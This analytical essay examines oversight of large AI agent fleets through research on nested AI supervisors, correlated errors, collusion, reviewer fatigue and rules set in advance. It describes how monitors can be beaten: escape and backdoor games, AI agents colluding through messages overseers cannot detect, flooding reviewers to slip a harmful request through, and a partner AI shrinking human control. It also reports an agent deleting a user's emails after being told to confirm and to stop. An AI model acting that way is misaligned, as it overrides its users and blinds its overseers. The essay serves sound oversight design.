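The defence works when the firm knows beforehand which decision a report will serve and which facts bear on it. If the board later wants to know whether the overpayments all went to the same few accounts, it can't find out from the hourly totals. No one could have listed the relevant facts in Liu's harder games either, because no player had yet worked out the rules. The defence also depends on honest reporting. A team that would lose its budget in a halt has a reason to record an overpayment as a gesture of goodwill, and the total will then look complete even though it omits that overpayment.

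## AI systems as supervisors in the middle layers

In a large fleet, AI systems would probably write most of these reports. The firm has 110 supervisory posts for its 1,000 agents, which run day and night. Covering one post around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours a week, so the firm would need 462 human supervisors. AI supervisors would remove most of the cost of employing them, but the board would then depend on supervisors that may have the same faults as the agents.

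### Where the idea came from

Researchers first proposed AI supervision as a way to train models. People can train a model by rating its answers, but only while they can tell good answers from bad ones. In 2018, Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed iterated amplification. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises it as building a training signal for a hard question by combining answers to easier subquestions. To judge a large refund, for example, a person could have copies of a weak model check the order, the delivery and the payment separately. A model trained on the combined answers could then help with harder questions in the next round.

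Jan Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling in the same year. A reward model learns to predict which outputs people prefer, and its predictions serve as feedback for another model. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which successively more capable reward models help train increasingly powerful systems.

Debate, a third proposal from 2018, has two models argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports that judges in later experiments did better with a debate than with a single adviser who had to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

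Nested oversight also works up from weaker to stronger models. A trusted model checks a stronger one, which then counts as trusted and checks a still stronger one.

### The odds along a chain

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, calculated how often such a chain would succeed. They treat each check as a game between a Guard, which oversees, and a Houdini, which tries to defeat the oversight. Both have Elo ratings, the measure of skill that chess players use. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard wins with probability

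1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Equal players each win half the time, and a Guard 400 points behind wins one game in 11.

Skill at the game depends on general ability. In the model, small gains in ability don't improve skill for a player below some minimum. Above the minimum, skill rises linearly until further ability stops helping, as it does for two perfect players of noughts and crosses. The slope of the line is the number of points of skill gained per point of general ability, and it can differ between Guards and Houdinis.

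Suppose the firm wants to oversee a model 400 points more capable than any it trusts. It can try this in one step, or first check a model 200 points up and use that one to check the target. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step. If both slopes are 1, *n* equal steps succeed with probability

[1 + 10^((D − A + A/*n*)/400)]^(−*n*).

A is the gap in general ability between the first Guard and the final Houdini, and D is the gap in their skill at the game. A is 400 in the table.

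| Gap in skill at the game (D) | One step | Two steps | Three steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 9.1% | 5.8% | 3.2% | 1.7% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 57.7% | 55.7% | 52.0% |
| −400 | 90.9% | 94.0% | 93.8% | 93.2% |

When D is 400, a Guard and a Houdini of the same general ability are evenly matched. At every step the Guard faces a slightly more capable opponent, so it wins less than half the time, however small the steps are. Each extra step therefore makes failure more likely.

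When D is 0, Houdini and the Guard are equally able, but the task gives the Guard a 400-point advantage. Splitting the climb into two steps raises the Guard's chance of winning each one from 50 to 76 per cent, which gives it a 57.7 per cent chance of winning both. Adding a third step raises the chance at each step only to 82 per cent, too little to offset the need for a third win. Even against an opponent of equal ability, the Guard would lose one game in 11, so a long enough chain will almost certainly fail.

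More layers therefore help only when the task favours the overseer, and then only up to a point. Checking a refund against the bank's records might favour the firm's supervisor, but deciding whether a long program is safe is less likely to.

The calculation also assumes that a model becomes trustworthy once a Guard has beaten it. A Guard that finds a hidden fault in a program prevents the harm from that fault, but doesn't make the model that wrote the program any safer. Someone would still have to retrain that model, or test it much more widely, before putting it in charge of other models.

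### Four games

Engels and colleagues estimated the slopes by having language models play four games against each other.

| Game | The Guard's task | Calculated success at a general gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five players try to identify one hidden opponent by discussion and vote | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the right answer after two models argue opposite sides | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An inspector looks for a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
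| Wargames | A monitor tries to keep a fictional AI from escaping in a story that another model narrates | 9.4% |

These rates assume the best number of steps for each game. The result for Debate is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time, whereas a Guard playing at random in the other games would almost never win.

In Debate, more capable models made better judges but no better debaters, which is what an overseer would want. This pattern did not hold on every set of questions, and on one of the four, judges barely improved either. In Backdoor Code, general capability helped the attacker more than the inspector. More capable models produced working backdoors more often, but inspectors found those backdoors no harder to detect. Engels and colleagues recommend choosing forms of oversight in which the Guard starts with an advantage and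 gains more from general capability than the Houdini does.

The experiments ran from February to April 2025 with 14 models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen 2 72B. Llama 3.2 3B was the weakest and ChatGPT-4o the strongest. One model was missing from Debate and another from Wargames. The measure of general ability was each model's score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. The scores spanned only 274 points, less than the 400-point gap in the table, so the success rates depend on the fitted lines continuing beyond the data.

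Engels and colleagues tested single steps and multiplied the results, so they did not play a nested game either. They accept that mistakes in a real chain may depend on each other. They also told the models to be deceptive instead of training them to be, and their backdoors were simpler than real attacks. There seems to be no independent replication. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), a study of deception in negotiations between models, cites the finding that success falls below 52 per cent at a gap of 400. That is true of all four games, but it doesn't show that success was below 14 per cent in three of them.

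The risk also accumulates if the firm repeats the process for each new generation of agents. If each generation has a 10 per cent chance of getting past its overseers and the failure is permanent, the chance that the first seven generations all stay under control is 48 per cent.

### Whether a second layer gives a second chance

An ordinary double check catches more errors than this chain. Suppose two supervisors each get 90 per cent of cases right and their mistakes are independent. If the second is trustworthy only because the first vetted it correctly, both must succeed, which happens 81 per cent of the time. If both instead examine every refund and either can stop it, they stop 99 per cent of the wrong ones.

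Escalation often depends on every layer working, rather than providing a double check, because a division supervisor sees only the cases that a team supervisor passes up. If the team passes up 90 per cent of the dangerous cases it cannot settle, and the division handles 90 per cent of those correctly, 19 per cent of the dangerous cases go wrong. More than half of these never reached the division, so a better division supervisor could not help with them, and the quality of the lowest layer matters most.

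### A medical system with three tiers

*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) introduces a system of this kind to check AI answers in healthcare. It imitates a hospital, where a nurse refers difficult cases to a physician, who refers them to a specialist.

One agent decides which kinds of expertise a case needs, and another assigns the chosen experts to tiers. The lowest tier has up to three agents, the middle tier two and the top tier one. All are general language models told to act as, for example, a pharmacist or a cardiologist. Each reports a level of risk, its confidence, its reasons and whether the case should go to a higher tier.

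A single agent can start an escalation, but the tier above can refuse it. The middle tier accepted 85 per cent of the cases sent to it, and the top tier accepted 70 per cent. A final agent then reads all the opinions and decides. The system can also ask for a human clinician.

Kim and colleagues compared the system with single models and other groups of agents on five benchmarks. The scores below are from four of them, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model. Higher scores are better.

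| Benchmark | Three tiers | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate answers to risky medical prompts | 64.6 | 60.6 |
| Triage choices that match a stated ethical priority | 62.0 | 57.1 |
| Multiple-choice questions on health and safety | 92.0 | 91.3 |
| Resistance to harmful requests that use images | 90.3 | 89.2 |

The last two differences are smaller than the scores' margins of error. The results on the fifth benchmark, MedSafetyBench, are hard to interpret because Kim and colleagues define its score as a measure of harm, so lower is safer, but treat higher scores as better when reporting the results.

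That contradiction also affects one of their ablation tests, which remove parts of a system to see what each contributes. On MedSafetyBench, removing the lowest tier reduced the score most and removing the top tier reduced it least. Kim and colleagues conclude that the lowest tier matters most for safety, but if lower scores are safer, the result would mean that removing this tier improved safety most. The comparison also removed three agents from the lowest tier and only one from the top.

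Another ablation varied which tiers used the strongest models. Using them only in the lowest tier was almost as safe as using them everywhere, while using them only at the top was less safe. This fits the way escalation works, since a strong model at the top cannot correct a case that a weaker one has already closed. A firm that assigns its best model to the division supervisor role, as it might its most experienced people, may therefore be using it in the wrong tier.

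On a small sample, the extra agents raised the cost per case to about six times that of a single model and the time from four seconds to 19. The firm's team supervisors have 90 seconds for each problem, so the delay was acceptable. Adding agents improved triage accuracy only up to a point. It rose from about 57 per cent with one agent to 69 per cent with six, then fell slightly.

### Confident agents that ask for a person

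Designers often have an AI system ask a person for help when it is unsure. But in Kim and colleagues' system, the agents that handled the cases sent to people tended to be more confident than those that handled the rest. When an agent's confidence was above 0.9, it had usually rated the case as high or critical risk.

Kim and colleagues see this as a sign that the system recognises cases that need human judgement. A simpler explanation is that the score measures an agent's confidence in its risk assessment, so an agent that is sure a case is dangerous will report high confidence and escalate it. Either way, a rule that escalated only low-confidence cases would have kept many of the most serious ones from reaching clinicians.

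The finding concerns the cases people received. The more worrying cases are those an agent confidently but wrongly rates as safe, and neither kind of rule would send these to a person. The firm can find them only by checking a random sample of the cases its supervisors closed.

When clinicians did take part, they improved the results. Six doctors worked through 20 triage cases and then reviewed the system's decisions. The system alone was right in eight cases, and with the doctors' feedback it was right in 12, or 60 per cent. The feedback did not make any of its correct answers wrong. The doctors averaged 51.8 per cent on their own, so the combination did better than either. But the gain was only four cases, and the doctors hardly agreed with each other when rating whether the system's recommendations were appropriate.

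### Supervisors with the same blind spots

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their oversight agents may make the same mistakes, especially if they run on the same model. How much this matters depends on the error correlation, which is 0 if two supervisors' mistakes are independent and 1 if they always make the same ones. If two supervisors each miss 10 per cent of wrong payments, and a wrong payment goes out only if both miss it, then 1 per cent of wrong payments go out when the correlation is 0 and 10 per cent when it is 1.

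| Error correlation | Wrong payments that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% |
| 0.56 | 6.0% |
| 1 | 10.0% |

If the two supervisors' misses have a correlation of 0.2, nearly three times as many wrong payments get through as when their misses are independent. At a correlation of 0.56, the second supervisor catches only four in ten of the wrong payments the first one missed, instead of nine in ten.

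The figure of 0.56 comes from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, who had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right more than 90 per cent of the time, but they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. For *n* judges with an average correlation of *r*, the effective number of independent judges is

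*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

For these three it is 1.4. The formula also sets a ceiling of 1/*r*, which no number of further judges can exceed.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar effect when nine models from seven families judged how the two sentences in a pair relate. In the main test, the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and their majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, against 71.8 per cent for the best single model. In two other tests, the best single model beat the panel. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9 per cent of cases. The right answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen, so some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. However, Kohli attributes only a small part of the panel's shortfall to difficult items.

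Panels can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on product data for online shops, found that a panel of 21 combinations of model and instructions was equivalent to only 2.6 independent judges but still outperformed each of its members. Hossain and colleagues likewise warn that the effective number of independent judges does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be. It does show how misleading it would be for the firm's board to count unanimous approval by nine AI supervisors as nine separate opinions.

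A supervisor can also share blind spots with the agent it oversees. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites research in which a language model recognised its own outputs and scored them higher than other models' outputs. It recommends running the supervisor on a different model from the agent.

A second model from another company may still make many of the same errors as the first. *SynthAVE* reports an error correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. But Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as three Gemini models did. The correlation between a leading model and a small, openly available one was much lower, at 0.07. Small models make more mistakes, however. Adding five of them to six leading models raised majority-vote accuracy from 90.0 to 91.5 per cent, while GPT, Claude and Grok by themselves reached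 93.3 per cent.

The firm would have to measure the overlap on its own work. It could give both supervisors a few hundred refunds whose correct outcomes are known and count how often they miss the same errors. The set should include real mistakes by the agents, because a supervisor might catch 90 per cent of the faults testers invent but only 60 per cent of those its own kind of model tends to make. A supervisor that checks another source of evidence, such as the bank's records, may reduce the overlap more than another model reading the same file.

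### Supervisors who side with the agents

Supervisors may also see a fault and keep quiet about it. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985 working paper, published as an article in 1986), the economist Jean Tirole analysed a hierarchy with a principal who owns the business, an agent who does the work and a supervisor who watches the agent. He argued that a coalition between supervisor and agent can greatly reduce both supervisory effort and communication within the hierarchy.

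In the model, the agent knows how easy the work is, but the principal sees only the result. An agent with easy work can pretend that it is hard and do less for the same pay. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of how easy the work is, which he can hide but cannot forge. An agent with easy work therefore has a reason to pay the supervisor to hide it.

Suppose a contractor gains $500 by passing off an easy job as a hard one. He would pay the supervisor up to $500 for silence, so the principal has to offer at least $500 for proof that the job was easy. If a fifth of any bribe is lost in keeping it secret, the supervisor would receive at most $400, so a $400 reward is enough. Preventing collusion this way makes supervision more expensive, and if the reward costs more than the proof is worth, the principal does better to tolerate some waste.

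*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes collusion to hide what a supervisor has found from collusion before the inspection, in which the agent pays the supervisor not to look. An AI supervisor that approved refunds without opening the files would have the same effect as the second type, even if no one had paid it. Its report of "no faults found" would be true, and the firm would discover the problem only by checking whether the supervisor had read the files.

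Tirole's solution is difficult to apply to AI systems because nobody knows how large a bribe the supervisor's reward must exceed. A supervisor and an agent that run on the same model might share a goal and collude without a bribe. *Law at the Speed of AI* also cites experiments in which AI agents colluded through messages that their overseer could not detect. In the Hugging Face attack, some agents risked failing their own tasks to help others, so rewarding each one separately does not guarantee that they will act as rivals.

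The firm could still reward an AI supervisor during training for each fault it reports, but the supervisor could then learn to invent faults. Tirole's model avoids this problem because the supervisor's proof cannot be forged. The firm could approximate this condition by rewarding only faults that a bank record or a customer confirms.

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes training supervisors to detect suspicious coordination and giving them no stake in the agents' main reward. For example, if the agents' reward depends on how many claims they close, the supervisor's should not. Separate rewards remove one incentive to leave collusion unreported, but the supervisor may have learned other goals that its designers don't know about.

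Kim and colleagues tested a cruder form of disloyalty by adding agents instructed to play down risks and resist escalation. Safety scores fell as more of these agents were added, though less than in two other multi-agent systems. The test does not cover a supervisor that behaves well until it oversees an agent it would protect.

### Who supervises the supervisors

If every supervisor needs a supervisor, the hierarchy has no end. The workload is the smaller part of this problem, because each level can check a sample of the level below. If an AI inspector audits 1 per cent of settled cases, or about 40 an hour, a person who rechecks 1 per cent of those sees about ten cases a day.

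Such a small sample may reveal little. If 5 per cent of the supervisors' decisions are wrong and the inspector misses half of these, the person would find a missed error about once every four days. The person could still manage to recheck 4 per cent of the inspector's cases, or 38 a day, and would then find about one missed error a day. A sample of this size can reveal common errors, but it would almost certainly miss a fault that occurs once a year.

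Economic theory gives some reason to stop adding layers of supervision early. In a term paper that extends Tirole's model, Xiong finds that adding a second supervisor alongside the first is always worth the cost, but adding a level above the supervisor's own supervisor never is. This is a student's result in a simplified model with bribes, so an AI company can't use it to decide how many layers to build, but it does illustrate that another layer has to prevent more loss than it costs.

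A firm could also have its supervisors check each other in a circle, so that no supervisor is at the top. A faulty supervisor would soon stand out if their mistakes were independent. But if all 100 team supervisors ran on the same model, they might approve each other's mistakes, and their complete agreement would look like good performance.

However many layers of supervision the firm adds, the last check has to be reliable without a supervisor above it. Simple software, such as the payment cap, is enough to enforce some limits. But it can't judge whether an unusual refund was fair, so a person is the last check on such questions.

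People are not always reliable in that role. Recchia and colleagues asked volunteers to judge answers from GPT-4, which the volunteers knew were mostly but not always right. After researching the questions online, the volunteers became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. The researchers also reanalysed an earlier experiment with more encouraging results and concluded that its participants had probably done well partly because they knew things the model did not. That advantage shrinks as models improve, so the person at the end of the chain needs evidence that does not come from the model.

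## What the humans at the top can still decide

The people at the top also need time to use their evidence. If each supervisory layer settles 90 per cent of its problems, 40 an hour reach the firm's board, which has 90 seconds for each. At 80 per cent, 160 an hour reach the board, and it has about 22 seconds for each.

Real fleets can be much larger than the firm's. OpenAI's hacking test, for example, involved tens of thousands of agents. If the firm ran 30,000 agents with the same two layers, each still settling 90 per cent of the cases it received, its board would receive 1,200 cases an hour, or one every three seconds. A third layer that also settled 90 per cent would reduce this to 120 an hour, or one every 30 seconds.

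The board could instead hire people to share the work. If a case takes ten minutes to judge properly, 40 cases an hour would keep about seven people busy, and 160 would keep 27 busy. To cover those caseloads around the clock, the firm would need 28 or 112 reviewers, respectively, working 40-hour weeks. Recent experiments suggest that ten minutes is reasonable for a complicated case, and that reviewers who take that long still miss many errors.

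### How often people catch an agent's mistakes

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology company to judge whether an agent had answered research questions correctly. They used three kinds of summary of what the agent had done.

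In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested people from outside the software industry. In one of three groups, 34 participants approved or refused each of 18 actions by a simulated personal assistant. Seven of the actions, such as buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the assistant's task.

| Study | What people checked | Wrong items they caught | Time taken |
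|---|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Code with a hidden defect | 39% (28 of 71) | 10.8 minutes when they caught it, 5.8 when they missed it |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Answers to research questions | 39% to 65%, depending on the summary | About 5 to 9 minutes |
| Yan | Single actions in plain language | 60% | About 8 seconds |

Yan's participants were quick because a short description told them what each action would do, and they only had to compare it with the task. A board could work faster if its cases came with similar descriptions, but it would then depend on whoever wrote them. The programmers' times are harder to interpret because those who caught a defect also had to repair it. The extra five minutes therefore do not prove that slower reading would have caught more.

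Reviewers were often confident when they were wrong. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a defect. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In another test with 12 people, the display helped them find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy, and it made them more confident in the answers they wrongly accepted.

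Knowledge of the subject seems to help more than familiarity with AI. Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17 per cent, although the groups had only seven and six people. Frequent users of AI agents did no better than others.

People also oversee agents better when something is visibly wrong. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 70 per cent of participants noticed and corrected overt mismatches, such as an extra item in a shopping cart. Otherwise they tended to follow the agent's path and became less aware of manipulative designs on the websites it used.

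Human reviewers also raise false alarms. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44 per cent of planted errors and objected to 10 per cent of correct ratings. If four of the board's 40 cases were wrong and its members did equally well, they would stop about two of the wrong decisions and three or four of the 36 correct ones, so most of the decisions they stopped would have been correct.

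### Overseers who lose practice

The cases that reach the board may also be the ones its members are least prepared for. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) trace this problem to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". By their account, Bainbridge saw that the more an automated system does, the more its operators lose the skill and awareness they need to step in. The firm's board members never handle ordinary refunds, so after a year they may not recognise an unusual one.

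Mitchell and colleagues conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They draw on research into automation, which has found that people accept a system's suggestions even when these are wrong and lose skills they no longer use. Some of their evidence is self-reported or comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, so it cannot show how quickly people who supervise agents get worse at it.

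The closest field evidence is *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a study of 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in reviewers' earlier reviews to 36.8 per cent in their later ones. Comments on specific lines fell by 22 per cent from the first tenth of the reviews to the last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period.

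Yu and colleagues think that reviewers became used to approving. Better code could also explain the increase in approvals and the drop in comments, because the agents were updated during the study and the researchers did not measure code quality. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that software practitioners describe clicking through familiar requests when tired or short of time, so habit is plausibly part of the explanation.

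Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They answer that people only have to assess the results a search engine returns, whereas they have to follow and authorise an agent's actions as they happen. Their remedies include regular work without AI, rotation between tasks, and having reviewers write down their own decision before seeing the agent's. The firm could have each board member settle a few ordinary refunds by hand every week. Writing down a decision first would be harder to fit into 90 seconds.

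They also warn of a feedback loop. If the firm trains its AI supervisors on what the board approves, a tired board will reward reports that are easy to approve. The supervisors could then learn to write smooth summaries that leave out the doubts a careful reader would want to see.

### When more escalation lets more danger through

A cautious designer might send every doubtful case to a person. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a model in which this makes a system safer up to a point and then more dangerous. Software gives each action of a coding agent a risk score and escalates those above a threshold. The reviewer judges perfectly up to some capacity C, and then tires. For the case in position ℓ, the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

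max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

Turan ran the model on 125 deliberately difficult actions. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 cases. The chance of catching one falls to 60 per cent by the 45th case and stays at 20 per cent from the 65th onward.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
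|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The software lets through too many dangerous actions by itself if it sends the reviewer less than the safest share of actions, but if it sends more, routine cases use up the reviewer's attention before the dangerous ones arrive.

This rise and fall in safety follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. Turan acknowledges that nobody measured it on people and proposes a human study to find the real curve. The numbers also depend on Turan's own judgement of which actions were dangerous. When three language models played reviewers with different attitudes to risk, they agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 1 is full agreement.

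The result also depends on the order in which the reviewer sees the cases. Suppose 160 cases reach the board in an hour, 16 of them are dangerous, and software flags 40 as suspicious, including 12 of the dangerous ones. If a reviewer with a capacity of 25 sees only the flagged cases, about five dangerous ones get through, because the reviewer misses about one and never sees the four that weren't flagged. If the reviewer works through all 160 in random order, about nine get through. If the reviewer sees all 160 but starts with the flagged cases, only about four do. Under the same assumption about fatigue, escalating everything can therefore be the safest choice if the firm sorts the queue. Sorting works only for cases that can wait.

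An attacker could exploit a tired reviewer by hiding one harmful request among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, when the software escalated 88 per cent of routine actions, an attack with 50 harmless requests had a 40 per cent chance of success. When it escalated 26 per cent, the attack always failed until the attacker sent about 100 harmless requests. Sorting would be a weaker defence here, because the attacker could make the harmless requests look suspicious too.

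### A right to decide that changes little

Board members with enough time and skill may still have little control, as a thought experiment about chess shows. An AI plays White, while a human and a second AI play Black together. The human may move only the queen, and only after rolling a six. The AI partner makes all the other moves and may also move the queen. The human tells the partner to put winning above everything else.

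If the human plays much worse than the partner, Black is more likely to lose when the human uses the right to move. The partner can therefore improve Black's chances by placing the other pieces so that the queen has few squares to go to. The partner has no hostile motive, and the human keeps formal control because any legal move is still allowed. But the human has less actual control, and loses more of it as the gap in skill grows.

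Something similar could happen in the firm. Suppose the AI division supervisors would decide 95 per cent of the escalated cases correctly, and the board 90 per cent. Of the 40 cases escalated each hour, the board would get four wrong and the supervisors two. If the firm has told the supervisors to minimise errors, they have a reason to send the board fewer cases, or only those in which every option has much the same effect, which would leave the board with full authority but less and less to decide.

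Critics object that the human in the story gave the wrong instruction. People want to play as well as win, so a partner that shared the human's goals would accept a somewhat higher chance of losing to leave the queen free. If the goal already includes the right amount of human control, the human has no reason to object when the partner pursues it. If the partner's goals differ from the human's, the human can bargain, for example by threatening to play badly unless the partner leaves the queen some room. The partner then has to negotiate or lock up its side's strongest piece.

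The thought experiment's author partly accepts this. A person could tell the machine how to weigh control against winning, and could then spoil the game only as far as the instruction allowed. But he doubts that anyone can know that an AI fully shares human goals. If many AI systems treat human decisions as a source of error, people could lose actual control even if the difference in goals is small. Other readers question whether this would always be bad, since limits on human choice may sometimes be justified, and people might not want to supervise AI forever once they have good reason to trust it.

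The objection about the instruction is sound, so the board has to say how many extra errors it will accept to keep making decisions itself. Two more an hour may be acceptable if its decisions protect the firm against supervisors whose goals turn out to be wrong, a risk that the 95 per cent figure doesn't reflect. The board also needs to check that its decisions take effect. The supervisors could record their own choice in each case before the board decides. If the board disagreed in five cases and four of those customers still got what the supervisors had chosen, its control would be mostly formal. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* had this difficulty with a single agent, which tried another approach after several refusals and left its user unsure whether it still respected the limit.

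### Deciding before the agents act

The main reply to all these difficulties is that people should set limits beforehand instead of trying to judge each action. Some developers who use agents already set limits before handing over a task. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes this as one of four kinds of oversight work, along with planning the task with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result.

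*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) develops the first kind into a theory. Before an agent starts, the person it works for writes a "normative agenda" of rules, constraints, values and conditions for escalation. The agent plans and acts within this agenda. Afterwards, the person inspects the results and the agent's stated reasons, and revises the agenda for the next round.

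Baum and colleagues give the example of an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. Approving every reply would cancel the benefit of having the agent, while a monthly review would come too late to stop a message that revealed unpublished work. An agenda could instead forbid the agent to mention unpublished results and require it to pass on any message from a journalist. They present the agenda as an addition to live supervision, since its escalation conditions determine when a person steps in.

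The proposal also makes the person who wrote the agenda answer for what the agent does, even without being at fault, because he or she had the chance to take precautions. The firm's board could not excuse a wrong refund by saying that it never saw the case.

The board would use its time better if it decided rules instead of individual cases. In an eight-hour day at 40 cases an hour, it makes 320 decisions and spends 90 seconds on each. In the same eight hours, it could spend an hour on each of eight rules, which software could then apply to every agent.

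Yan's experiment directly tested limits set beforehand, with discouraging results. Before the simulated day began, another group of 35 participants set four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information. They blocked only 39.6 per cent of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 59.6 per cent among people who were asked to approve each action.

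The main reason is that 114 of the 140 rules were "ask", which left the decision until the assistant made a request. Participants who had written rules then approved 67 per cent of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 40 per cent among people who had written none. Fatigue cannot easily explain the difference, since the rule-writers faced about 11 requests and the others about 18.

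The rules that did settle something performed better. They decided 46 of these actions in advance and blocked 31 (67 per cent). This is weak evidence, because the people who chose firm rules may have been more cautious to begin with, and because Yan assigned some of the rule-writers to their group without randomising, to make up numbers. The experiment shows that people avoid committing themselves when the design lets them, but it doesn't show how well firm limits would work if a board had to choose them.

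A limit also has to constrain what the agent actually does. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. Software outside the agent can enforce a rule more reliably, but it must first identify which tools the rule covers. When Yan had a language model classify tools by their consequences, a "never" rule missed 14 per cent of the tools it should have blocked.

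### A case nobody foresaw

In Yan's experiment, every action that went beyond the task fell into one of the four categories, so no participant had to rely on rules that overlooked the danger. A board would eventually have to rely on such rules.

Suppose a heater the firm sells begins to catch fire. Sixty customers a day ask for their $40 back. Each claim is valid and far below the $200 limit, so the agents pay within seconds and close the cases. The board's agenda is about money, and no rule requires an agent to warn other customers or take the heater off sale. Escalating uncertain cases does not help, because the agents are certain the refunds are due.

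A human clerk would probably mention the fires to a colleague by the fifth claim. Baum and colleagues point out that people absorb an organisation's purposes through training and conversation, and that an AI agent has no comparable background, so its overseers have to write the purposes down. The firm's agenda could include a broad value such as protecting customers from harm, but the agent would still have to judge whether that value applies to a routine refund. The board can test that judgement only with examples somebody has thought of.

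A rule forbidding everything the agenda does not expressly permit would not catch this case either, because it stops only new kinds of action, and paying a $40 refund is a familiar action in new circumstances.

A general alarm would do better. If the heater normally brings five claims a day, an alarm set at three times that number goes off on the first day. Whoever sets it only has to expect that trouble with a product tends to produce claims, and doesn't have to foresee the fires. If the firm sells 2,000 products and each sets off one false alarm a year, the board receives five or six a day and can spend more than an hour on each. The alarm would miss a danger that produced few claims, such as a rare but fatal fault.

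Inspection would eventually reveal the pattern, and the board would add a rule for next time. That is good enough when the firm can repair the harm afterwards, as it can with most wrong refunds, but it is too late to prevent the first house fire. Limits set beforehand therefore work for unforeseen cases only if a general condition covers the case, the agent interprets the agenda well, or the harm can be repaired later. Once the alarm goes off, the board can decide whether to stop selling the heater, which is a decision that suits it.

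### The oversight gap

A company needs a way to tell whether its supervision is keeping up. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) define the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight a process needs and how much it gets. They developed the idea for AI companies that use AI in their own research. They distinguish oversight capacity, such as staff, expertise and monitoring tools, from the oversight a company achieves with it.

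The firm's 40 cases an hour need ten minutes each, or 400 minutes of review. A board that spends 90 seconds on each case provides only 60 minutes. If the firm hires seven reviewers, it has enough capacity, but they may still approve cases without reading them, and even careful reviewers may miss errors. If four of the 40 cases are wrong and the reviewers catch 40 per cent of those, two or three wrong decisions an hour still go through.

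Automation widens the gap when agents produce more work to check, when fewer people remain to check it, or when those people no longer know the details of the work. It narrows the gap when AI makes fewer mistakes than people did, frees staff for oversight, or supplies better monitoring tools. Agents also leave fuller records than human employees, and a company can watch them continuously without invading anyone's privacy.

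Chan and colleagues recommend tracking several measures together, including how staff spend their time, how often AI systems subvert their instructions, and what past reviews failed to catch. They focus on changes in the need for oversight because people disagree about how much speed to give up for safety, and therefore about the right level of oversight. The firm could still see the gap widening if its agents doubled to 2,000 while the hours of review and the share of errors caught stayed the same.

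### What Article 14 asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act turns some of these expectations into law by making human oversight a central safeguard for high-risk AI systems. According to Mitchell and colleagues, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's outputs, and remain alert to their own tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to intervene, and to disregard, override or reverse its outputs.

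Many agents will fall outside these rules. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, explain that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if it is intended for use in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. An agent that decides who gets a place on a training course would probably be high-risk, while one that only issues refunds for an online shop probably would not.

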